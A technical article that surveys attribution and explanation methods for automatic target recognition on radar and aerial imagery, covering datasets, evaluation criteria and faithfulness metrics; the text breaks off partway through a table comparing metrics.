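# Judging explanation methods for automatic target recognition against safety-critical requirements

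## What is automatic target recognition, and why explain its decisions?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is the use of software to detect and classify targets in sensor data. A target is any object the user is looking for, civilian or military. Reconnaissance is the best-known application, but *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) also lists disaster assessment, urban management and emergency rescue. Most current systems are deep neural networks, which learn from labelled examples to tell objects apart. People don't write the rules these networks follow, and can't read them directly from the networks' internal numbers. Explanation methods are meant to address this, usually by marking the parts of an image that contributed most to a particular label. Where a wrong label could lead to deaths, people need to know how far to trust those marks.

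### From sensor to label

Much ATR research uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR). An aircraft or satellite sends out radar pulses as it moves, and a processor combines the echoes from many points along the flight path into one image of the ground. SAR works at night and through cloud.

Lincoln Laboratory, an American research centre, produced the first complete SAR ATR system in 1993. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes its three stages. Pre-screening quickly scans a large scene and discards the areas that clearly contain no target. Discrimination examines the remaining patches more closely and is meant to reject natural features that resemble a target. Classification then assigns each surviving patch a category, sometimes down to the model, such as a Boeing 737 as opposed to an Airbus A330. Researchers now usually refer to the first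 two stages together as detection.

Much published work skips detection and starts with a chip, a small image (often 128 pixels square) already cropped around one object. The network scores each class on a fixed list, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. A basic classifier of this kind assigns a label even when the vehicle in the chip is not on the list.

A full system has to search the whole scene and return positions as well as labels, so it can also miss an object or raise a false alarm over a rock. An explanation of a chip's label has to show why the network chose that class over the others. In a whole scene, someone may also want to know why the system marked one spot and passed over another, and a missed object has no label to explain. Good results on chips, for the classifier or its explanations, are therefore weak evidence about the search that precedes classification.

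### What a SAR image contains

A SAR chip of a vehicle has three regions: the target, its shadow and the surrounding clutter. The target usually appears as a cluster of bright points, without the continuous surfaces a photograph would show. According to NASA's guide to reading SAR images, buildings and bridges show up as bright spots because their corners send the radar energy straight back, while calm water looks black because it reflects the beam away. The radar shadow is the ground behind the vehicle that the vehicle hides from the beam. Raynal (2015), in *Leveraging the Information in the Shadows of Synthetic Aperture Radar*, notes that the shadow lengthens with the height of the object and shortens as the radar looks down more steeply. Clutter is the return from the grass, soil, trees or buildings around the object. Speckle, a graininess caused by echoes reinforcing and cancelling one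 another, runs through the image.

A SAR image can mislead in ways a photograph does not. Doerry and Bickel (2024), in *Notes on Synthetic Aperture Radar Image Quality*, reproduce an image of a tank that appears to have three gun barrels, though the real tank had one. Some of the energy came straight back from the barrel, and some took longer routes with one or two bounces off the ground. Those later echoes produced the two extra barrels. Tall objects can also seem to topple towards the sensor, an effect called layover, because the echo from the top arrives before the echo from the foot. Zhou and colleagues point out that even a small change of viewing angle can alter which parts of a vehicle appear brightest. The same truck may look different after a slight turn, and two different trucks may look alike.

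Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* that an analyst may need months of training and years of practice to master telling military vehicles apart in such images. Raynal considers the shadow the most intuitive part, since it looks much like the shadow an observer would see if the sun were where the radar is.

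The most common kind of explanation is an attribution map, which scores each pixel or region of an image by its importance to the model's output. Anyone can recognise a highlighted wheel in a photograph of a car, but on a SAR chip even a specialist may be unable to say whether the highlighted patch is the edge of a turret, a ghost barrel or a chance bright speckle.

ATR also works on infrared images, which record the heat objects give off, and on ordinary photographs and video. Both are closer to what people are used to seeing, so a highlighted engine or wheel is easier to recognise. But a vehicle's heat pattern changes after the engine stops, and an ordinary camera needs light and clear air.

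### Three datasets

Most of the SAR evidence on explanations comes from a few collections of vehicle chips, and the contents of those collections limit what the evidence can show.

The oldest is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which the US Air Force Research Laboratory, the defence research agency DARPA and Sandia National Laboratories produced in 1995 and 1996 with an airborne radar. Its ten classes are called military vehicles, and most are tanks, armoured carriers or self-propelled guns, but Ramirez and colleagues describe one as a general-purpose truck and another, the D7, as a bulldozer. In the standard test, networks train on chips taken at a depression angle of 17° (the angle below the horizontal at which the radar looks down) and are tested on new chips taken at 15°. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle*, counts 3,671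 training chips and 3,203 test chips. Networks now score about 99%, but the test is easy compared with real use because the vehicles sit in the middle of the chip, on grass, and the two angles differ by only two degrees. More than half of SAR ATR studies still rely on MSTAR, according to Liu and colleagues.

Cost is a large part of the reason. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, an article on the second collection, says that flying a radar costs far more than taking pictures with a camera and that new SAR datasets are likely to be rare. SAMPLE, which the Air Force Research Laboratory released in 2019, is meant to ease the shortage through simulation. It pairs each measured chip with a synthetic one generated from a three-dimensional model of the same vehicle at the same angles. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train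 ATR Models* (2026) reports 806 pairs for training and 539 for testing, across ten classes, five of which also occur in MSTAR.

Researchers often train a network on the synthetic half of SAMPLE and test it on the measured half. They can also use the pairs to compare a network's explanations for two versions of the same view. The versions differ most in the background. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) describes the synthetic ground as a uniform random rough surface, with visibly different speckle and clutter from the measured ground. The vehicles match better than they would in practice, because SAMPLE's makers had detailed records of the vehicles they were modelling. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* says such records are unlikely to be available in the field.

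ATRNet-STAR is the newest dataset and by far the largest. Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built it to replace MSTAR. It covers 40 types of civilian vehicle, from small cars to buses and heavy trucks. A drone-borne radar imaged them in two frequency bands and at depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. The five scenes are city, factory, sandstone, woodland and bare soil, though only 11 of the 40 types appear in the last two. The vehicles sit off-centre and each has a bounding box, so researchers can check where in the chip an attribution map assigns importance. Shaya found that the published total of 194,324 images counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems, and worked with 97,375 chips. One official test uses the two plain scenes for training and the three cluttered ones for testing, which is much closer to what a fielded system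 would face.

### Who needs an explanation

Accuracy measures the share of a particular test set that a network labels correctly, not what the network relied on to label it. In *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*, Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) give this as the reason for looking inside the network, since one with a high score may be using real features of the vehicle or information unrelated to it. Several kinds of people want to know which it is using, and their needs differ.

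Developers use explanations to look for faults in the network before release. An explanation that is occasionally misleading is still useful to them because it suggests where to look, and they can then check for a fault by running thousands of image chips, altering them or retraining the network.

A safety assessor gathers evidence for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. One striking heat map is very weak evidence, because the assessor needs to know how often the explanation method itself is wrong and under what conditions.

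The operator must decide what to do with each detection, often with little time. *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation of this decision for the Future Combat Air System, a European programme to replace current fighter aircraft. A drone flies ahead of the main force over ground where military vehicles stand among civilian buildings. ATR software marks what it classifies as air defence systems in the video and displays a heat map meant to show the features that decided each classification. The operator confirms each detection, rejects it or flags it for further investigation, but cannot test the heat map. Osswald and colleagues built the simulation to start discussion of the ethics, and they report no measurement of whether the heat maps led to better choices.

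After an incident, an investigator works backwards from one decision, often one already known to be wrong. The investigator has more time, but the work depends on someone having kept the exact image and model version. Hindsight can also mislead, because once the outcome is known, almost any highlighted patch of the image can look like the cause.

### Four criteria

An explanation is causally valid if changing the features it identifies would change the decision in the way it implies. Suppose a map attributes the label "T-72" to the tank's gun barrel. If a researcher replaces the barrel with ordinary clutter and the T-72 score hardly changes, the explanation is not causally valid. This is a practical concern because a network that Shaya trained and tested on MSTAR chips with the vehicle blanked out still reached 73.3% accuracy.

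An explanation is stable if it stays the same under ordinary changes that should not matter. Some methods use random sampling, so two runs on the same image chip can produce different maps. If one run highlights the turret of a T-72 and the other highlights its shadow, while the label stays the same, an operator has no reason to prefer either map.

Robustness is whether an explanation stays correct when the input is degraded, worst-case or deliberately altered. For example, radio interference may streak the image, or an adversary may alter it slightly so that the label stays "truck" but the highlighted region moves from the truck to a nearby tree. Bauer and colleagues instead use "robustness" for how a map responds to small changes in the input, which overlaps with stability as defined above.

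An explanation is usable if the intended person makes better decisions with it than without it. For example, heat maps are usable for reviewing detections if operators who see them reject more false detections than operators who see only the labels, without also rejecting more true ones. Operators may like the maps or trust the system more because of them, but neither shows that their decisions have improved.

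A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a program that ignored the network and always highlighted the middle of the chip would be perfectly stable, because its output would never change. Its maps would also look right on MSTAR, where the vehicle is always in the middle, but they would contain no information about the network. Bauer and colleagues cite research showing that some widely used attribution methods come close to this, producing maps that do not depend on the model's learned parameters.

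A causally valid map can also score poorly on stability. If a network switches from one cue to another between two nearly identical chips, a causally valid map has to switch too, which lowers its stability score. Causal validity can also conflict with usability. An analyst may dismiss a map that highlights the grass beside a tank, even when the network used the grass to make its decision. Bauer and colleagues likewise argue that a map can defy a domain expert's expectations and still be valid.

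Explanations are harder to check than labels. Researchers can compare a label with a record. For ATRNet-STAR, for instance, deployment records and reference photographs showed which vehicle stood where. No such record exists of which pixels made a network choose "bus". An expert can outline the vehicle, but that only shows what the network should have used. Researchers can inspect every step of the network's arithmetic, but the largest network that Bauer and colleagues examined has 134 million parameters, and there is no correct summary of the arithmetic to compare an explanation with. So when an attribution map highlights the clutter beside a vehicle, either the network relied on the clutter or the map is wrong, and the map alone cannot show which.

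## How do the explanation methods work?

Most explanation methods take an image, a trained network and a label to explain, and return an attribution map. White-box methods calculate the map from the network's internal values. Black-box methods only feed the network images and record its output scores, so they also work on software whose supplier keeps the internals secret. White-box maps usually take a fraction of a second, while a black-box map can take minutes.

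### Gradients

A network's score for a class depends on every pixel in the image. The gradient gives, for each pixel, how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The simplest attribution map plots the size of the gradient:

$$\text{importance of pixel } i = \left|\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Here $x$ is the image, $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, and $F(x)$ is the score for the chosen class. The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

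A gradient can miss an important input because it describes only the effect of very small changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single input. The score equals the input from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger inputs. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, so the input appears unimportant, even though setting it to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0.

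Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$ to the real image:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The baseline represents the absence of information and is usually a black image. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the baseline gradually turns into the real image. Software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps and computes a gradient at each one. In the single-input example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an importance of 1, which equals the change in the score. In general, the pixel scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

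Completeness determines the sum of the pixel scores but not how to divide it among the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to pixels with equal values and interchangeable roles. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists other sets of axioms that lead to the same formula, but notes that each set fixes the type of method and the path in advance. The user still has to choose the baseline.

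The choice of baseline matters a great deal on radar chips. A radar shadow is nearly black, so with a black baseline $x_i - x'_i$ is close to zero, and the shadow gets almost no importance even if the network depends on it. Bauer and colleagues warn of this and suggest other methods for studying shadows, including plain gradients and Input×Gradient. Input×Gradient is a doubtful choice because it multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value, so the shadow disappears again if the software codes black as zero. Another option is GradientSHAP, which averages integrated gradients over several baselines, each a copy of the image with random noise added.

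### Activation maps

A convolutional network passes small filters over the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid that records where a certain pattern occurs. Class activation mapping (CAM) turned the last set of feature maps into an attribution map, but it only worked on networks with a particular final layer. *Grad-CAM* (2016) extended the idea to many more networks by using gradients:

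$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k\Big)$$

$A^k$ is feature map $k$, $Z$ is the number of cells in its grid, and $y^c$ is the score for class $c$. The weight $w_k$ is the average gradient over the grid. Grad-CAM adds the feature maps using these weights, then applies ReLU, which sets negative totals to zero and so removes evidence against the class. It then enlarges the resulting map to the size of the image. Because the gradients are computed from one class's score, "truck" and "bus" get different maps.

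Grad-CAM maps are coarse. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) applied Grad-CAM to a network whose last grid has only 2 × 2 cells for a 64 × 64 pixel image. Each cell covers a block 32 pixels wide, which could hold much of a vehicle on a SAR chip.

Several variants try to improve on Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ uses higher-order derivatives to find boundaries better. Score-CAM replaces the gradients with extra runs of the network, which makes it slower. Layer-CAM and HiResCAM keep a separate gradient for every cell instead of one average per feature map. Self-Matching CAM, designed for radar, multiplies the feature maps by the SAR image.

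Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Weight Self-Matching Visual Explanation for CNNs on SAR Images*, built on that last idea with a method called MS-CAM. They compared six methods by eye on 14 radar images of ships and aircraft. The methods designed for photographs gave diffuse highlights, and Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted the background, while MS-CAM covered almost the whole target. They concluded that MS-CAM reflects the network's attention more accurately. But MS-CAM multiplies by the image, which favours bright targets whether or not the network used them and removes dark shadows. The Grad-CAM maps that highlighted the background could have been correct if the network was relying on it.

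### Occlusion and RISE

Occlusion covers one patch of the image with a baseline value, runs the network again and records how far the class score falls. Repeating this across the image gives a map of the score drops. Smaller patches give a finer map but need more runs. Bauer and colleagues used 3 × 3 pixel squares in feature ablation, a closely related method. Covering a 128 × 128 pixel chip with squares of that size takes about 1,850 runs.

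Hiding one patch at a time can miss redundant evidence. If a tank's turret and its gun barrel are each enough for the label "T-72", hiding either one changes nothing, so both look unimportant.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide random combinations of regions instead. RISE draws a small grid of random ones and zeros, stretches it to the size of the image with smooth edges, and shifts it by a random number of pixels. Multiplying the image by this mask turns the hidden regions black. The network then scores the masked image. After $N$ masks, the importance of pixel $\lambda$ is:

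$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N \cdot \mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(x\odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

$M_i(\lambda)$ is 1 if mask $i$ leaves the pixel visible and 0 if it hides it. $F(x \odot M_i)$ is the class score for the masked image, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the chance that a pixel stays visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, apart from the smoothing, this estimates the average class score over all masks that leave the pixel visible.

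An example with invented scores shows the arithmetic. Suppose a chip has four regions: a truck's cab, its cargo bed, a tree and some grass. RISE draws three masks, and each region has a 50% chance of staying visible in each mask.

| Mask | Visible regions | Score for "truck" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cab, cargo bed | 0.9 |
| 2 | Cab, tree | 0.6 |
| 3 | Cargo bed, grass | 0.3 |

For each region, the method adds the scores of the masks that show it. The cab gets 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5, the cargo bed 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, the tree 0.6 and the grass 0.3. The method then divides each sum by $N \cdot \mathbb{E}[M]$, which is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The final values are 1.0 for the cab, 0.8 for the cargo bed, 0.4 for the tree and 0.2 for the grass.

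Three masks are far too few. The cargo bed scores twice as high as the tree only because two masks showed the bed and one showed the tree. The average "truck" score was 0.6 whether the bed or the tree was visible. With thousands of masks, every region is visible in about half of them, so this imbalance disappears.

Even then, the value of a region that has no effect on the network settles at the average score over all masks, not at zero, because the scores also reflect whatever else was visible, so only the differences between regions are informative.

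Black masks also cause a problem on radar images. Shadows are already dark, so masking one barely changes the chip, and masking grass creates a dark patch that may look like a new shadow.

### LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME, from 2016, fits a simple model that imitates the network's behaviour around one image. It divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels, and hides random sets of them. After recording the network's score each time, it fits a linear equation to the results:

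$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi_k z_k$$

There are $K$ superpixels, and $z_k$ is 1 when superpixel $k$ is visible and 0 when it is hidden. The fitted number $\phi_k$ is that superpixel's importance, and a negative value means that the superpixel lowers the score. But a linear equation can't represent combinations. If the network outputs "truck" only when the cab and the cargo bed are both visible, LIME just divides the importance between them.

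In *LIME-Assisted Automatic Target Recognition with SAR Images*, Oveis, Giusti and colleagues (2023) applied LIME to MSTAR. They turned its output into a second measure for the operator to read alongside the class score, and used it to examine how much recognition depended on the target versus the background.

KernelSHAP, from 2017, uses the same linear equation but weights the samples so that each $\phi_k$ approximates a Shapley value. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who join a game one at a time. A player's share is the average change in the payoff when that player joins, over every possible order. In an image, the players are pixels or superpixels and the payoff is the class score. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that an image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 players, so evaluating one order would take 10,000 runs of the network. KernelSHAP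 avoids this by grouping pixels and fitting the equation to a sample of combinations.

Shapley values and integrated gradients can disagree even when both calculations are exact. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline for both is 0. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline. The Shapley method gives each input half the credit, because whichever input is added second raises the score from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

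Superpixels are a particular problem for small vehicles. If the edge of a truck fills a quarter of a square superpixel 16 pixels wide, KernelSHAP shows or hides all 256 pixels together, so the 64 truck pixels and 192 background pixels get the same importance. Bauer and colleagues saw this on SAMPLE chips, where square superpixels covered parts of both the vehicle and its surroundings, and KernelSHAP's maps were noisy and poorly localised.

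Smaller squares would separate the two better, but a reliable fit would need many more runs. A 128-pixel chip has 64 squares if each is 16 pixels wide and 1,024 if each is 4 pixels wide, and each square is an unknown in the fit. Hiding a very small square may also change the score too little to measure.

### Attention maps

A vision transformer is a network that cuts the image into patches and passes information between them. In each layer it computes attention weights, which determine how much information each patch takes from every other patch. The transformer that Jia and colleagues tested has 256 patches and 12 layers, with three sets of weights per layer. Attention rollout, a common way to turn these weights into a map, averages the sets within each layer and multiplies the averages across layers. The final map estimates how much each patch contributed to the summary that the network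 uses to compute its class scores.

Rollout produces the same map for every class, because the network computes its attention weights once and derives all the class scores from the result. If the network gives 50% to "truck" and 40% to "bus", a bright patch on the map may have supported "truck", supported "bus" or counted against both. Rollout also simplifies the network's computation. Jia and colleagues note that, when classifying an image, a transformer does not average and multiply its attention weights as rollout does.

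A later method by Chefer and colleagues makes the map class-specific by combining attention with gradients from the chosen class. Grad-CAM is another option for some transformers, such as Swin, which keeps its features in a grid that matches the image's layout. Grad-CAM can use that grid much as it uses the feature grid in a convolutional network.

### Explaining a detector

An explanation method for a classifier always has one class score to track. A detector produces thousands of candidate boxes, each with a position and class scores, and then discards weak candidates and duplicates. Hiding part of the image may move a box, change its label or remove it. An explanation method that tracked only the class score would miss that a box had moved to a different vehicle.

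D-RISE solves this by scoring the box and the class together. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, kept the masks of RISE but replaced the class score with a measure of similarity between the detection they wanted to explain, $d_t$, and a candidate from the masked image, $d_j$:

$$s(d_t,d_j) = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t,L_j)\cdot\frac{P_t\cdot P_j}{\|P_t\|\,\|P_j\|}\cdot O_j$$

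IoU (intersection over union) is the area that the two boxes $L_t$ and $L_j$ share, divided by the total area they cover. The middle term compares their lists of class probabilities, $P_t$ and $P_j$. $O_j$ is the detector's confidence that the candidate box contains any object, and D-RISE leaves it out for detectors that do not produce it. The highest similarity among the candidates becomes the mask's weight.

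Suppose a mask leaves the box almost in place, with an IoU of 0.9 and an object confidence of 0.9, but changes the label, so that the class similarity drops to 0.2. The mask's weight is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9, or about 0.16. A mask that kept the correct label but left the box badly placed would also get a low weight.

D-RISE can also explain a missed object, because the user can supply a box and label that the detector never produced. It can reveal evidence outside the box as well, such as the ski poles that the detector used to find the skis in one photograph.

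D-RISE is slow. With 5,000 masks, it took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3, which finds and labels objects in a single step, and about 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them.

Some detectors need changes to the D-RISE formula. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) adapted D-RISE to the standard YOLOv8 detector by concentrating on box position and object confidence. Such a map can show why the detector found an object in a certain place, but it is weak evidence about why the detector assigned the label "truck".

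*Enhancing Safety and Reliability of Object Detection in Aerial Imagery* (Ben Hassine, 2026), a master's thesis carried out with the German Aerospace Center (DLR), compared black-box and white-box methods on vehicles photographed from the air. The detector, YOLOv11, was trained on data from 748 large aerial photographs containing 215,986 labelled vehicles. The black-box methods were D-RISE, D-CLOSE (which builds its masks from superpixels of several sizes) and SODEx (which reduces the detector to a single confidence score for one box and then applies LIME). These methods needed 1,000 to 5,000 forward passes per explanation. The white-box methods Grad-CAM and HiResCAM needed one forward and one backward pass, and took less than 200 milliseconds.

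Ben Hassine calculates that explaining 10,000 detections at the black-box rate would take tens of millions of passes. This assumes new masks for every detection, but D-RISE can reuse one set of masked images for all the vehicles in an image, so crowded scenes would need far fewer passes.

The fast methods gave poor maps because YOLOv11 takes each candidate box's confidence from a single grid cell. The finest grid has 6,400 cells, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole grid, which leaves weights that contain very little information about location. HiResCAM keeps the few cells where the gradient isn't zero, but stretching them to the size of the image gives only a small blob near the middle of the box.

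Ben Hassine's own method replaces the stretching step with an estimate of each cell's receptive field, the part of the image that can influence the cell. It has five steps:

1. Run HiResCAM to find the grid cells that contributed to the detection, often between one and five.
2. For each of these cells, compute the gradient of its activation with respect to every pixel in the original image. Take the size of the gradient, blur it slightly and rescale it.
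3. Multiply this pixel map by the cell's HiResCAM weight.
4. Add the maps of all the cells to get a map for the box.
5. Repeat for every candidate box that overlaps the chosen box with an IoU above 0.45, and average the maps according to the boxes' confidence.

The method needs only one forward pass, but the number of backward passes grows with the number of cells and overlapping boxes. Ben Hassine describes it as about ten times faster than the black-box methods and equally faithful. The published faithfulness scores cover only three examples, too few to establish that it is equally faithful.

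Step 2 also has a gap, because the pixel map shows what affects the cell as a whole, while the detection may depend on only some of the cell's features. A pixel can therefore look important because it influences a feature that played no part in detecting the vehicle. Using only the size of the gradient also hides whether brightening the pixel would strengthen or weaken the cell's response.

For one car that the detector missed, the slower D-RISE maps marked a building in front of the car as lowering the detector's confidence. When Ben Hassine blacked out the building, the detector found the car with a confidence of 0.51, above its cut-off of 0.25. D-CLOSE could not have revealed the building's effect, because it discards regions that lower the confidence.

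### Which methods are still in use?

Most of these methods are between five and thirteen years old, which is a long time in machine learning, but researchers still use them. Grad-CAM has largely replaced the original CAM.

| Method | Introduced | Runs of the network per map | Recent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 2013 | 1 forward, 1 backward | Ben Hassine, as part of the receptive-field method |
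| Occlusion | 2013 | 1 per patch | Chip-factory inspection, cited by Jia and colleagues |
| Grad-CAM | 2016 | 1 forward, 1 backward | Sun and colleagues, Jia and colleagues |
| LIME | 2016 | Hundreds to thousands | Ben Hassine, as part of SODEx |
| Integrated gradients | 2017 | 20 to 300 | Chip-factory inspection, cited by Jia and colleagues |
| KernelSHAP | 2017 | Depends on the number of superpixels | Bauer and colleagues, in 2024 |
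| RISE and D-RISE | 2018 and 2020 | Usually thousands | Jia and colleagues, Ben Hassine |
| Attention rollout | 2020 | 1 forward | Jia and colleagues |

Research on explaining object detectors is growing quickly. *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025) reports 1,070 search results for explainable AI and object detection from 2022 and 3,680 from 2024.

Researchers often run several methods on the same image and look for agreement. Agreement is more informative when the methods work differently. Bauer and colleagues found that methods of the same type tended to produce similar maps on SAMPLE, so two gradient methods may agree only because they share a weakness.

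### Recognisers built to be interpretable

Designers can build a recogniser whose decision is made up of meaningful parts, instead of explaining a finished network. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) bases those parts on radar physics. At high frequencies, a vehicle's echo is roughly the sum of echoes from simple shapes, known as scattering centres, such as dihedrals (two flat surfaces that meet at a right angle) and trihedrals (three such surfaces). Engineers can tell these shapes apart by the length of the scattering centre and by how its echo changes with frequency.

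The method first fits scattering centres to the radar signal and groups them into components, usually six. An ordinary deep network then converts the SAR image and an image of each component into features, long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning.

The decomposition has two stages. In the first, a module learns to split the features of the SAR image into parts that resemble the features of the individual components. It also learns to keep the vehicle classes distinct, since components that matched the physics perfectly might not be enough to tell two vehicles apart. In the second stage, a matrix factorisation (a way of writing a large table of numbers as a product of smaller ones) removes one component after another:

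$$X \approx U_1 W_1 V_1^{\top}, \qquad W_i - W_{i+1} = P^i$$

$X$ is the table of image features, $W_1$ is a compressed version of it, and $U_1$ and $V_1$ connect the two. $P^i$ holds the features of component $i$, so each step subtracts one component from what remains. A single-layer classifier then computes the score for each class as a learned weighted sum of the component values.

Wang and colleagues report 99.96% accuracy on MSTAR with 220 training chips per class, and 92.25% with ten. Making the model interpretable therefore reduced accuracy little, if at all, on this easy test. The decomposition errors were also small, below 0.015 in the first stage.

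By design, the last step computes the class score as a weighted sum, so anyone can calculate exactly how much each component added to it. A post-hoc map doesn't provide this certainty, because a separate procedure produces it.

The design does not guarantee that the components represent what they are named after. Their features still come from an ordinary deep network, and a small decomposition error shows only that two sets of features match. Wang and colleagues say that any independent components with a clear meaning could replace the physical ones. They also offer two ways of grouping the scattering centres. One strictly follows the physical types, but the other uses a general clustering algorithm, so one component may mix several shapes.

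Their interpretability tests measure how similar the components are within a class, how well they separate the classes and how small the decomposition error is. A more direct test would remove a real dihedral from the vehicle and check that the matching component shrinks. Without that test, part of the value of a component called "dihedral" might come from the trees behind the truck, even if the weighted sum is exact.

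## How can an explanation be scored when the right one is unknown?

Researchers have no correct map to compare an attribution map with, so they compare it with the network's behaviour. For faithfulness metrics, they alter the image, run the network again and check whether the class score changes as the map implies. If a map marks a tank's turret as the main evidence for "T-72", hiding the turret should lower the T-72 score more than hiding a patch of grass. Localization metrics are simpler and measure how much of the map falls on the object. Some researchers also build test images for which the correct explanation is known, but it isn't known for real radar images.

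### Faithfulness metrics

In the formulas below, $F(x)$ is the network's score for the chosen class. $x^{\setminus S}$ is the image with the pixels in set $S$ replaced by a baseline value, and $x^{S}$ is the image with only those pixels kept.

Deletion and insertion, which first appeared with RISE, test the order in which a map ranks the pixels. Deletion removes the most important pixels first and records the class score after each step. Insertion starts with an empty or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. The result is the area under the curve of scores, which is roughly their average:

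$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} F\big(x^{\setminus S_k}\big), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} F\big(x^{S_k}\big)$$

$S_k$ contains the $k$ highest-ranked pixels out of $n$. A good map has a low deletion score, because the class score collapses early, and a high insertion score, because it recovers early.

Both results also depend on things other than the map's quality. If one network gives the full image a score of 0.99 and another gives it 0.60, the second network's deletion curve starts lower, so the area under it can be smaller even if the map is worse. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) therefore normalises the curves before comparing networks. The map's smoothness also affects both results. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) reports that blurring a map improved its insertion score and worsened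 its deletion score.

Two other metrics test the importance values themselves. Faithfulness correlation removes many random sets of pixels, all of the same size. For each set, it compares the total importance on the map with the actual fall in the score:

$$\mathrm{FC} = \underset{S}{\mathrm{corr}}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\;\; F(x)-F(x^{\setminus S})\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the importance of pixel $i$. A value of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly.

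Infidelity measures how far the map's predictions are from the actual changes:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top} I - [F(x)-F(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ is a random change subtracted from the image, and $\phi^{\top} I$ is the fall in the score that the map predicts from that change. If the map predicts a fall of 0.4 and the score falls by 0.1, the squared error is 0.09. Lower infidelity is better. Doubling every value on a map changes its infidelity but not its faithfulness correlation.

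Sufficiency and comprehensiveness come from research on text, and they test a selected set of features, $R$, such as the top 10% of pixels:

$$\mathrm{SUFF} = F(x)-F(x^{R}), \qquad \mathrm{COMP} = F(x)-F(x^{\setminus R})$$

Sufficiency measures how much the network's confidence in its label drops when only the selected part of the input is kept. The drop should be small, because the selection should be enough to support the label. Comprehensiveness measures the drop when the selected part is removed, which should be large if the network relied on that part.

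### Two maps, two winners

These metrics can disagree even when every measurement is exact. Suppose a network labels a chip "T-72" only if it detects part of the gun (the turret or the barrel) and something that shows the vehicle's outline (the hull or the shadow). The scores here are invented.

| Visible regions | Score for "T-72" |
|---|---|
| All four | 0.95 |
| Turret and hull | 0.85 |
| Barrel and shadow | 0.70 |
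| Turret and barrel | 0.60 |
| Hull and shadow | 0.20 |

Map A marks the turret and hull. Map B marks the turret and barrel.

| Metric | Map A | Map B | Better map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10 | 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 | A |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25 | 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 | B |

Both maps are partly right. Map A marks enough evidence for the label, but the network can still reach that label from the barrel and shadow if this evidence is hidden. Map B marks all the gun evidence, so hiding it sharply lowers the score, but the gun alone doesn't give the network an outline.

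Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove a stronger result by constructing one model score and three maps of the same decision such that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rate a different map best. Adding a feature never lowers the score in this example, so the disagreement doesn't depend on the model behaving strangely.

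### Choosing a metric

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements are mostly not measurement errors. "Faithful" means that an explanation is accurate about the model, but nothing in a map specifies what it should be accurate about. One reader may think the marked region is enough for the label, while another thinks it is necessary. Shanklin and colleagues break each metric down into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original (comparison), what counts as a good response from the model (assessment), and how to combine the results (aggregation).

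| Metric | Comparison | Assessment | Aggregation |
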